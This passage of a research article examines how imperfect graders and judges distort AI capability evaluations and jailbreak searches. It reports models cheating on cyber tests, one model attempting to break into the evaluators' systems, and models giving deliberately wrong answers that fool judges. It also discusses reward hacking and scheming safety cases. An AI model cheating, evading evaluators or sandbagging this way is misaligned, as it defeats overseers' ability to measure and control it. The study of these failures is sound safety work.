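| As above | 8% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Grader passes 5% of failures | 2% | Almost 100% | 39% |
| Grader passes 0.1% of failures | 47% | 61% | 39% |
| Grader passes 0.01% of failures | 90% | 39% | 39% |
| Grader recognizes every success | 9% | 99.6% | 39% |
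| Grader recognizes 45% of successes | 4% | 99.5% | 39% |
| System succeeds in 1% of trials | 48% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| System succeeds in 0.01% of trials | 0.9% | 99.4% | 5% |

When successes are rare, a grader's positive verdicts become barely more trustworthy if it catches every success. Lowering its false-positive rate, the share of failures it passes, helps far more. As a rough rule, most positive verdicts are wrong unless that rate is lower than the system's true success rate.

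For the same reason, precision measured on a balanced set of examples is a poor guide to precision in a search for rare successes. The HarmBench classifier described earlier had a precision of 84%, but people had marked about 45% of the responses in that test as harmful. Its results imply that it wrongly marked about 15% of the harmless responses as harmful. If only one response in 1,000 were truly harmful, a classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of about 0.6%.

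These calculations hold the false-positive rate fixed, but a search can raise it, as in the earlier example of the configuration with longer and more confident answers. When successes are this rare, the search may select a configuration that never succeeds. If a configuration always failed but the grader passed 5% of its trials, it would outscore a configuration with the rates in the first row of the table, for which the grader passes only about 1% of trials.

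### A ceiling that more attempts can't raise

An attacker or evaluator cannot overcome a weak grader by trying many more times. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains why, using resampling, which means producing answers until a verifier accepts one. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

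Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a single task:

chance of returning a correct answer = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here N is the number of attempts and s is the chance that the grader accepts any one attempt. With the rates in the example above, the formula gives a chance of 0.09% after one attempt, 5.5% after 100 and 8.2% after 500. That chance can never exceed the precision of 8.3%, however large N is.

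Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each task's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

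Those models are long out of date, and the original tests were unusually thin, but the argument about the ceiling depends on neither and holds for any grader with false positives.

Iyengar measured a different rate, the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and found on three coding benchmarks that it rises with the model's ability. Both results can be true, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of its accepted answers are right, but the verifier catches a smaller share of its mistakes. This is a concern for evaluators because they usually test the strongest model they have.

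Across a set of tasks, extra attempts can make accepted answers less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model has an 87% chance of success per attempt on 58% of tasks, and a 13% chance on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails the tests, the task is probably a hard one, so a program that first passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and one that first passes on the third attempt is correct 42% of the time. For the same reason, a first success after hundreds of failures deserves more suspicion than a success on the first try.

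The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a false positive at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computing were free. When they set the harm high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers the precision ceiling if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Language-model judges met this condition on a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

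### Measuring the rise and fall

If the score's only errors are false positives, the true outcome levels off as search gets harder. It can also fall while the score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) first measured this systematically.

Measuring this effect with people would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so researchers at OpenAI used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the gold standard. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels as proxies. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

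The gold score rose at first and later fell under both optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the answers from those the original model would give. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

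d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

The gold score R, measured from the original model's average, then follows:

- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln(d))

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

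Because d grows very slowly with n, the decline can be hard to notice. If the gold score peaks at n = 100, then under the formula it still has about three-quarters of its peak gain at n = 10,000 and loses the rest only at around n = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves the answers much further, and the researchers warn against using d to compare it with best-of-n.

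Proxies that were larger or trained on more data lost their value more slowly. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is weak evidence that stronger systems don't exploit a grader more, because the experiment tested only two language model sizes.

The gold standard was a model, so the experiment does not measure any gap between gold labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

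Later work has changed the interpretation more than the basic finding. Gao and colleagues thought the decline came mainly from extremal Goodhart, as optimized answers moved away from those in the proxy's training data. Theorists have since worked out more precisely which kinds of error produce a decline. Iyengar's analysis of choosing the top-scoring answer shows that, for pass-or-fail outcomes, the success rate levels off at the fraction of the grader's very highest-scoring answers that actually pass. The best-of-n formula predicts an unlimited loss, so it must eventually fail for a success rate, which can't drop below zero.

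### When does the true outcome fall?

The effect of harder search depends heavily on how common very large grading errors are. If a grader's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a very large error than from very high quality.

Suppose a grader scores 999 in 1,000 configurations correctly, but the remaining one triggers a fault and gets a random score far above any correct score. The table compares this grader with the earlier one, whose errors were normally distributed and varied as much as true quality.

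| Configurations tried | Winner's true quality, normal errors | Winner's true quality, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The grader with rare faults is better for small searches, but it is useless for very large ones because a search of 10,000 configurations will almost certainly find a fault. An evaluator who checked 50 random configurations against expert verdicts would still have a 95% chance of finding no errors.

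*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law from a strong one. In the weak form, pushing the score higher stops helping but does no harm, for instance when true quality has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution. In the strong form, higher scores go with worse outcomes among the top candidates. This can happen when the errors follow a power law with heavier tails than true quality has.

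They also give a rough limit for that second case. If ρ is the correlation between score and true quality, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of all candidates. A search that picks the best of 100 candidates is selecting the top 1%, and doing that safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The best judge in Landesberg's comparison reached 0.87. The limit is far too strict for well-behaved errors, but you can't tell from a correlation alone which kind of error a judge makes.

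Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of true quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the true quality of the highest-scoring candidates falls back to the average, so the search achieves nothing. They also found that a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, doesn't reliably prevent this. Gao and colleagues had already found that such a penalty had no lasting benefit and acted much like stopping the training early.

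Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. One medium-sized model's scores on 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normally distributed, and when they searched for texts with extreme scores, they found none large enough to cause a collapse. So heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. However, a stronger search might have found worse errors, and OpenAI's reward models may have been different.

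Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that the errors depend on true quality. They give an example in which no error is heavy-tailed and the grader is right on average at every level of quality. The grader makes large errors about mediocre candidates, those within one standard deviation of the average, and none about the rest. The very highest scores then all belong to mediocre candidates that the grader happened to overrate. A judge might behave like this if it could recognize excellent and terrible plans but had to guess about those in between. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops the theory without assuming that errors are independent of true quality.

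### When is it harmless to optimize a proxy?

The safest case is a grader with no false positives, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. A flag check comes close if reaching the flag is the outcome the evaluator cares about. False negatives matter much less in these cases because, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, the system can try again until the grader accepts a correct answer, provided that the grader doesn't reject every correct answer the system can produce.

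A search with an imperfect grader still makes a good choice if the expected true outcome keeps rising with the score, up to the highest scores the search reaches. Normal errors that are independent of true quality meet this condition. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with such errors, true quality can increase without limit if nothing else limits it. The winning score will still be too high, so the choice of configuration is reliable under this condition, but the score the evaluator reports is not.

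Errors also do no harm to the choice if they affect every configuration equally. Iyengar proves this for forecasts of success, and the same reasoning applies to any score:

true outcome of the best configuration − true outcome of the chosen one ≤ largest error − smallest error

If a judge overrates every configuration by 20 to 23 percentage points, the one it scores highest is at most three points worse than the best one in the search. The judges in the SecRespond study were close to this case, since they differed mainly in strictness.

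Finally, a search can be too small for the errors to matter. Iyengar shows that false positives lower the chance of returning a correct answer by at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the false-positive rate. If the rate is 1%, the chance falls by at most five percentage points over five attempts, but over 500 attempts the bound is 500 points, which is uninformative because the chance can't fall by more than 100.

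## What has happened when searches met imperfect graders?

A search can pick a bad winner because the winner had lucky runs, because the grader keeps making the same mistake, or because the model under test produces work that looks better than it is. The mathematics of selection is similar in each case, but evaluators need different evidence to detect each one.

| Cause | Example | If evaluators rerun the winner | If experts recheck its answers |
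|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A configuration happens to succeed in most of its few runs | Its lead shrinks | They agree with the grader |
| Systematic grader error | A judge accepts any plan that sounds confident | Its lead remains | They overturn many verdicts |
| Behaviour of the tested model | A model gives convincing but wrong answers | Its lead remains | They overturn a verdict only if they spot the error |

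### Misled by luck alone

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three ways of searching for scaffolds that answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it without error. The scaffolds could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question. The simplest search sampled 50 independent designs from a language model. Of the two more elaborate searches, ShinkaEvolve scored about 60 candidates and ADAS scored up to 90. Each search kept the scaffold that did best on the 2024 questions, and the researchers compared these scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

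Every winning scaffold's accuracy fell by more than 10% on the new questions from 2025. The researchers also tested majority voting, which runs the model on each question five or ten times and submits the most common answer. Its accuracy fell by about 5%, probably because the new questions were harder. On those questions, it beat every scaffold the searches had found.

The grader was exact, so the searches must have been following noise in the scores. Each score came from 90 answers, three attempts at each of the competition's 30 questions. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing a score's standard deviation to half a percentage point would take about 60 attempts per question. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be √20 times as large, or about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about five points too high by luck, roughly the size of the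 winners' extra drop. Reruns support this explanation, because the winners' scores also fell when the researchers gave them ten attempts at each of the 2024 questions, which a harder exam can't explain.

Noise also distorted the comparison between search methods. The simplest search seemed at first to have found the best scaffold, but after the reruns, its top scaffold and ShinkaEvolve's were indistinguishable in performance.

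An evaluator who trusted these searches would have overstated how well the winners performed and missed a simple configuration that did better. When looking for dangerous capabilities, missing the better configuration is the more serious mistake. The simplest search did find a good scaffold, which performed about as well as ten-vote majority voting, once the researchers scored its promising candidates more carefully. HarnessFlow also found improvements that held up on fresh tasks, though it compared fewer scaffolds and ran each one more often.

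Luck is likely to be at least as large a problem when experts grade dangerous tasks. Successes are often rare, runs can be expensive, and a judge that marks the same answer differently on different days adds noise. Majority voting is also harder to use as a fallback, because two long research plans never match exactly, as two numbers can.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An evaluator who cares how a system reached its answer needs more than an exact check of that answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on AIME questions and two other sets of mathematics problems. In their main tests, a model wrote many solutions to each problem and a reward model helped choose one. A program compared the final answer with the key, and people then read the reasoning line by line. They called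 a right answer a false positive if the solution skipped an essential step, misused a theorem, misread the problem or contained a wrong calculation.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of solutions, whether the program or people did the marking, but the gap between the two measures never closed. More sampling therefore brought real gains, which the automatic score overstated. This problem is much milder than the decline in OpenAI's reward-model experiments.

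False positives made up a larger share of the right answers on harder problems, and were more common among general-purpose models than among models trained for mathematics. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model had a higher rate than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, mainly because its solutions skipped more steps and contained more logical errors. Some of that difference may be in presentation, since a solution can skip a step without being wrong.

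The problem was worse when the researchers counted a question as solved if any attempt gave the right answer. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time, whereas they would almost never include a long random flag.

These models are old, and Wang and colleagues did not test any that reason at length before answering, so today's rates may be quite different. How well the finding applies to dangerous tasks depends on the task. A working exploit is dangerous even if the reasoning behind it is muddled. But one wrong step in a laboratory plan can ruin the result, and a grader that looks only for the right method or materials will miss it. The step that gave people credit for requesting the right materials for DNA assembly had this weakness.

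### An audit of judges on selected answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined how well judges recognize harmful answers in the results of automated searches. The study ran five searches against four open models, using 100 harmful requests. One of the five was a baseline that just repeated the plain request. A search succeeds on a request if it gets the model to comply when it should refuse.

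One of the searches made up to 10,000 attempts per request, too many for people to read, so an automatic judge called StrongREJECT filtered the answers first. People labeled only the answers it flagged as harmful. They rated each of these from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

The paper gives the number of labels as 6,442 in one passage and 6,642 elsewhere. The larger number is right, because it is the sum of 2,370 labels from the researchers and 4,272 from a labeling service. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total, when they are 22%. If the count of 1,437 is correct, more than three-quarters of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless.

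Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a selection of 2,746 labeled answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The judges' overall accuracy ranged from 51% to 59%. Making them stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one judge, JailJudge, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on answers from a Llama model.

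One of the four judges was the HarmBench classifier, which was right 90% of the time when Gao tested it. Both results can be true, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the answers that are easy to judge. If 900 out of 1,000 answers are obvious refusals, a judge that recognizes those and guesses about the rest is right 95% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on the other 100. A judge that agreed with StrongREJECT about every answer would also score 50% on the audit's balanced selection. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the four judges grade ordinary answers, but strong evidence that they could barely correct StrongREJECT's mistakes. Anyone who uses a second judge to check the winners of a search is likewise giving it answers that the first judge has already scored highly, rightly or wrongly.

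Other audits show how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on which answers are checked. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labeled 240 answers, a sample that deliberately included many on which judges disagreed. They found 108 too ambiguous for a clear verdict. On the other 132, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time and Llama Guard 77%.

Judges are much more accurate when success leaves a visible trace. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) examines attacks on AI agents that count as successful only if a specific effect appears in the record of the run. The researchers hand-checked equal numbers of reported successes and failures, and agreed with one judge 94% of the time and with another 98%. Every error was a false positive, which implies precision of 88% and 96%, respectively.

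Schwinn and colleagues also tested one search with and without a judge's verdicts to guide what it tried next. JailJudge's AUROC was 0.64 without this feedback and 0.48 with it. A search that had learned to exploit errors shared by several judges would produce this pattern, but the comparison covers only one judge and one model. A broader comparison isn't possible because the paper is inconsistent about whether another of the searches used a judge's feedback.

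### The best search became the worst

In one of the audit's comparisons, the search with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false positives. It was the search that made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave it the most chances to find a harmless answer that a judge would flag. Schwinn and colleagues used a simple correction:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

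For example, a search that reports success on 90 of 100 requests with 20% precision has a corrected total of 18. Another that reports 60 successes with 50% precision has a corrected total of 30, so it now ranks higher.

This correction suits a search that stops at the first flagged answer. It can be too harsh when a search finds several flagged answers to the same request, because only one of them has to be harmful. If a request has K flagged answers and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is:

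1 − (1 − precision)^K

With ten flagged answers per request and a precision of 20%, the chance that at least one is a real success is 89%, and the first search would have succeeded on about 80 requests instead of 18. But a judge that misgrades one answer to a request will probably misgrade similar ones, so the true number lies between 18 and 80. The reversal is a good reason to distrust reported success rates, but it doesn't prove that the search was the worst of the five.

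*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) used the more generous correction and found that a search guided by an imperfect judge still produced more harm than the method it started from. An imperfect judge can therefore guide a search to a more effective method, though how much more effective depends on how independent the judge's mistakes were.

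The audit also examined whether answers became more harmful as the searches progressed. People's ratings stayed roughly flat, which Schwinn and colleagues interpret as the searches exploiting quirks of the judges. However, people rated only flagged answers. If the number of flagged answers rises from 10 to 100 while a fifth of them remain harmful, the number of harmful answers rises from 2 to 20 and the average rating doesn't change. The researchers acknowledge that this filter probably explains why ratings were already fairly high at the start. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so the audit did not reproduce OpenAI's finding that the proxy score rises while the gold score falls.

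### Unanimous and wrong

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several of the 100 requests, the four judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong. Schwinn and colleagues also tested judges on answers that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' mistakes were independent, each judge should have been about as accurate on these answers as usual. But one was right only 17% of the time and another 30%. An evaluator who took agreement between these judges as confirmation would have accepted many false positives.

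Human labels have weaknesses too. In the audit, people judged whether an answer complied with the request, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as fully harmful. StrongREJECT's precision would probably have been even lower if they had judged whether the instructions worked. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labeling service's assignments and agreed with 95% of its verdicts, which suggests that the labels were at least consistent.

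Human labels are less reliable in disputed cases. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabeled all 84 answers on which a judge and a person had disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and overturned the person's label in 18 of them. By the original labels, the judge had missed 74 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, the opposite of the error pattern in StrongREJECT. Because the recheck covered only disagreements, it could raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it.

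The accuracy figures from the coin-flip audit don't apply directly to expert-graded dangerous tasks. The tested models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the judges date from 2024. A modern judge with an expert's checklist may do far better, as the SecRespond results suggest. But deciding whether a biological plan would work takes much more expertise than deciding whether an answer complies with a request. The finding most likely to apply is that judges share mistakes, so an answer selected because one judge scored it highly will often get high scores from the others.

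Newer judges may share some of these weaknesses. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* reports preliminary tests of four judges on four benchmarks, including persuasion and misuse, in which no judge was reliable on all four. Changes in formatting, wording or length could cause errors, and a search over prompts constantly makes such changes.

### When the tested model causes the error

Even an exact grader can give misleading results if the tested model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cyber tests in which models had to find a flag within a defined scope. Every model AISI checked for cheating sometimes tried it, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. A flag obtained this way is still correct, so the grader records a success.

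During one test, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but a success on that task would have given a search no useful information. The search might also have kept a configuration for being good at cheating.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheat that it missed in those results. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

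When only an expert can grade a task, a model may also give an answer that sounds dangerous but would not work. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with subtly wrong or otherwise harmless content, even when they could refuse. These answers fooled every judge of model outputs that the researchers tested, and more capable models produced more convincing ones. How readily models did this varied unpredictably, even within one model family, and the researchers found no clear cause.

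This behaviour differs from ordinary incompetence because the model may have the knowledge to answer correctly. If a judge accepts the wrong answers, the evaluator will overestimate the harm they could do, but an evaluator whose expert finds the errors may wrongly conclude that the model lacks that knowledge. A search makes both problems worse because it favours the prompts and scaffolds that produce the most convincing wrong answers. Panfilov and colleagues found that such answers interfered with existing automated searches for ways around safeguards.

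The coin-flip audit would not have detected this because its labels measured compliance, so a flawed answer that appeared to comply fully would have counted as harmful.

Some obviously wrong answers fool automated judges. *Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chatbot, asked how to write hate mail, recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four judges called the answer harmful, but a person did not. The researchers assembled 5,000 misleading or nonsensical answers that most current judges wrongly flag as harmful, and trained small models to prefer such answers when their safeguards fail. A developer could therefore train a model to do this as a defence, and evaluators who relied on those judges would not notice.

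It is unclear how often this happens in dangerous-capability tests. Pandey and colleagues say that models usually give correct, usable content once their safeguards fail, but Panfilov and colleagues found that some leading models tend to do the opposite. Evaluators often test versions with fewer safeguards, which should give a model less reason to disguise a refusal, but neither study establishes how much that helps. The risk is greatest for written plans in fields such as biology, where a judge can't test the content and one wrong detail can make a plan useless. The risk is lower in cyber tests that run the exploit, because a deliberately broken one fails.

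## What follows from a high proxy score, and from a low one?

When a model fails a proxy task, evaluators may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability, and its developer may release it with ordinary safeguards. When it passes, evaluators may conclude that it has the capability. Both conclusions depend on assumptions that the score alone can't establish.

### Ruling danger out

The argument from a low score has four premises:

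- A system that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task.
- If the system could do the proxy task, the evaluators would have found a configuration that does it.
- The grader would have recognized that success.
- The grader recorded no success.

If all four premises are true, the system can't do the dangerous task. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) discuss the premises about the proxy and elicitation, and add the assumption that evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause harm. They want developers to publish and defend such assumptions, but believe that nobody can currently justify many of them.

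As with milestones, a system that fails the proxy may still succeed by a route that doesn't depend on it. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to rule out such routes if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which may find routes that no human would consider.

Google DeepMind's safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on a premise of this kind. The company argued that a model with its own hidden aims would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of severe harm that required no such stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release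 at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

Both accidents show that one change can cause enormous damage if it gets past ordinary checks, but because neither was deliberate, they don't show how a saboteur would escape notice. The reviewers considered Gemini's failures moderate evidence that it couldn't reliably do the test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use.

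The premise about elicitation is also hard to defend. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because nobody can tell when elicitation has gone far enough. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in early tests, but 71% on a single attempt with a new scaffold from the Naptime project.

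A similar jump occurred on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published scientific results. The leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the model's score as 42% with the benchmark's own scaffold, and the page for the Claude Code scaffold lists it as 78%. The higher-scoring run cost about half as much, so a larger budget does not explain the improvement. Grading errors had also hidden some successes. The organizers corrected these errors by hand and then declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

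Evaluators concerned about misuse only need to get more out of a model than any attacker could. They don't need a true upper bound on its capabilities, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge. Evaluators may have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose much of it if someone steals or publishes the model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, recommend improving prompts, training and scaffolds until the gains become small, and setting the alert threshold low enough to allow for later improvements.

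### Ruling danger in

Inferring a dangerous capability from a high proxy score requires two main assumptions. The first is that a system able to do the proxy task can also do the dangerous task, or nearly do it. The second is that the recorded success is real.

An easy test is usually better for ruling out danger, and a demanding one is better for showing it. Anyone who can guide the production of a virus probably knows basic virology, so failing a virology quiz is good evidence that a model can't do it, but passing shows little. If novices produced a harmless virus only when they had AI help, that would be much stronger evidence of danger. If they failed even with that help, the result would be harder to interpret, because people with more experience or time might succeed.

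Even a lower bound on capability is safe only if the recorded success is real. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests whose overall result is the highest level of danger detected. They assume that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the result can be too low but never too high. The chance that the tests miss a system that has crossed a threshold is:

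P(miss) = exp(−area under r between the threshold and the system's true level)

The function r describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If r is 0.5 at every level, the tests have a 61% chance of missing a system one level above the threshold and a 22% chance of missing one that is three levels above it. Evaluators may therefore learn late that a system has crossed the threshold. If the tests also produce false positives, evaluators may announce a crossing that never happened.

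*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports such a false positive in its own benchmark. One task asked for software that simulates fluid flow. The grader gave full marks to a 134-line program with no solver, after the researchers renamed one of the program's outputs. The grader accepted a figure that the program reported about itself instead of recalculating it. The researchers withdrew an earlier claim about what the models had achieved.

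### What does a longer search add?

Medical tests involve a similar trade-off. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* compares two tests for a patient with a 50% chance of being ill. With 98% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a negative result lowers that chance to 2.4%, but a positive one raises it to only 83%. With the two percentages swapped, a positive result raises it to 97.6%, but a negative one lowers it to only 17%.

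A longer search makes a capability test more sensitive and less specific, because every system gets more chances to pass. Suppose a capable system succeeds in 1% of trials and an incapable one never does. The grader passes 90% of successes and 0.1% of failures, and its errors are independent. An evaluator initially thinks the system is 50% likely to be capable, and counts the test as positive if any trial passes.

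| Trials | Capable system gets a pass | Incapable system gets a pass | Chance it is capable after a pass | Chance it is capable after no pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 72% | 1% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% | Almost 0% |

More searching makes a failure more reassuring and a pass less alarming, until a pass provides no information at all.

The meaning of a low score also depends on how likely the capability seemed before the test. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* warns doctors that a negative result on a sensitive test can mislead when the disease is common. If similar models already have the capability, an evaluator might reasonably start with a 90% chance that the new system has it too. Then 500 trials without a pass would leave a 9% chance, instead of 1%. The same failed test therefore becomes less reassuring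 as AI improves.

### How can a search hide a capability?

The table assumes that the grader recognizes 90% of successes, whatever method the system uses. If a system succeeds only by a method that the grader always rejects, it will pass no more often than an incapable system, and even thousands of failing grades will not be evidence that it lacks the capability.

An adaptive search adds to the problem because it uses the scores to decide which configurations to develop. Suppose evaluators test advice on harmless laboratory experiments, using a checklist based on the usual method. Configuration A recommends that method, while configuration B recommends an unfamiliar one that works more often but that the judge usually marks wrong. For simplicity, suppose also that the judge never passes advice that fails.

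| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 | 100 |
| Real successes | 10 | 30 |
| Share of successes the judge recognizes | 90% | 20% |
| Successes recorded | 9 | 6 |

The search selects A and spends its remaining budget on it. Suppose this raises A's true success rate to 15%. The evaluator reports 13.5% and concludes that the model is below an alert threshold of 20%, although the search had already tried a configuration that succeeds 30% of the time. More trials would only make this wrong choice more likely. The judge's precision is 100%, so an expert who rechecked every success the judge reported would find no mistake.

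The ranking reverses because the judge's errors differ between the two configurations. When they are the same for all configurations, they shrink differences according to a quantity that *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A grader that accepts 5% of failures and rejects 60% of successes has a J of 0.35. It would shrink a real difference of 20 percentage points to an expected difference of 7.

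False negatives can easily look like failures by the model. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their graders, of which 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. Some pass marks were impossible to reach with the method the task prescribed.

Other graders mostly make the opposite mistake, passing wrong solutions. *OpenSkill* (2026) describes an agent that improves itself using a substitute for the real tests. The substitute disagreed with the real tests 33 times, with 25 false positives and eight false negatives. In five of the false negatives, it broke down completely and scored a correct solution at 0%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a grader's errors push the final score in a particular direction.

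False negatives may also be most common on the hardest problems, where a search most needs accurate scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders, mostly in training. In one of these studies, a grader without reference answers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

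Gupta and Joshi conclude that false positives usually do more harm in training than false negatives, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Models can sometimes work around false negatives. In one experiment, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the grader rejected English. A search for dangerous capabilities may not recover so easily if it has dropped the configuration that works. Keeping several candidates, as HarnessFlow does, would give B another chance.

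A search that drops candidates too early can go wrong even if its grader is accurate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI for robots, notes that short comparisons are unreliable before a system has become competent. Likewise, a complicated scaffold might score lower than a simple one at first and overtake it after a few repairs.

### After models pass the easy tests

Barnett and Thiergart's two papers date from 2024, before models passed most of the easy tests. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action" because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

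In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models' results on quick tests no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but didn't support a strong argument that it was high.

A common complaint is that these tests can reassure people but never alarm them. Everyone treats a model that fails as safe, but when a model passes, people say the test was too easy and write a harder one. This could continue until a dangerous model has passed every available test without convincing anyone to take burdensome precautions.

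The usual reply is that a pass on a simple test can trigger a more intensive one, so the simple test doesn't have to settle the question. Doctors use screening this way, and *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* points out that a positive screening result doesn't by itself establish that a person has the condition.

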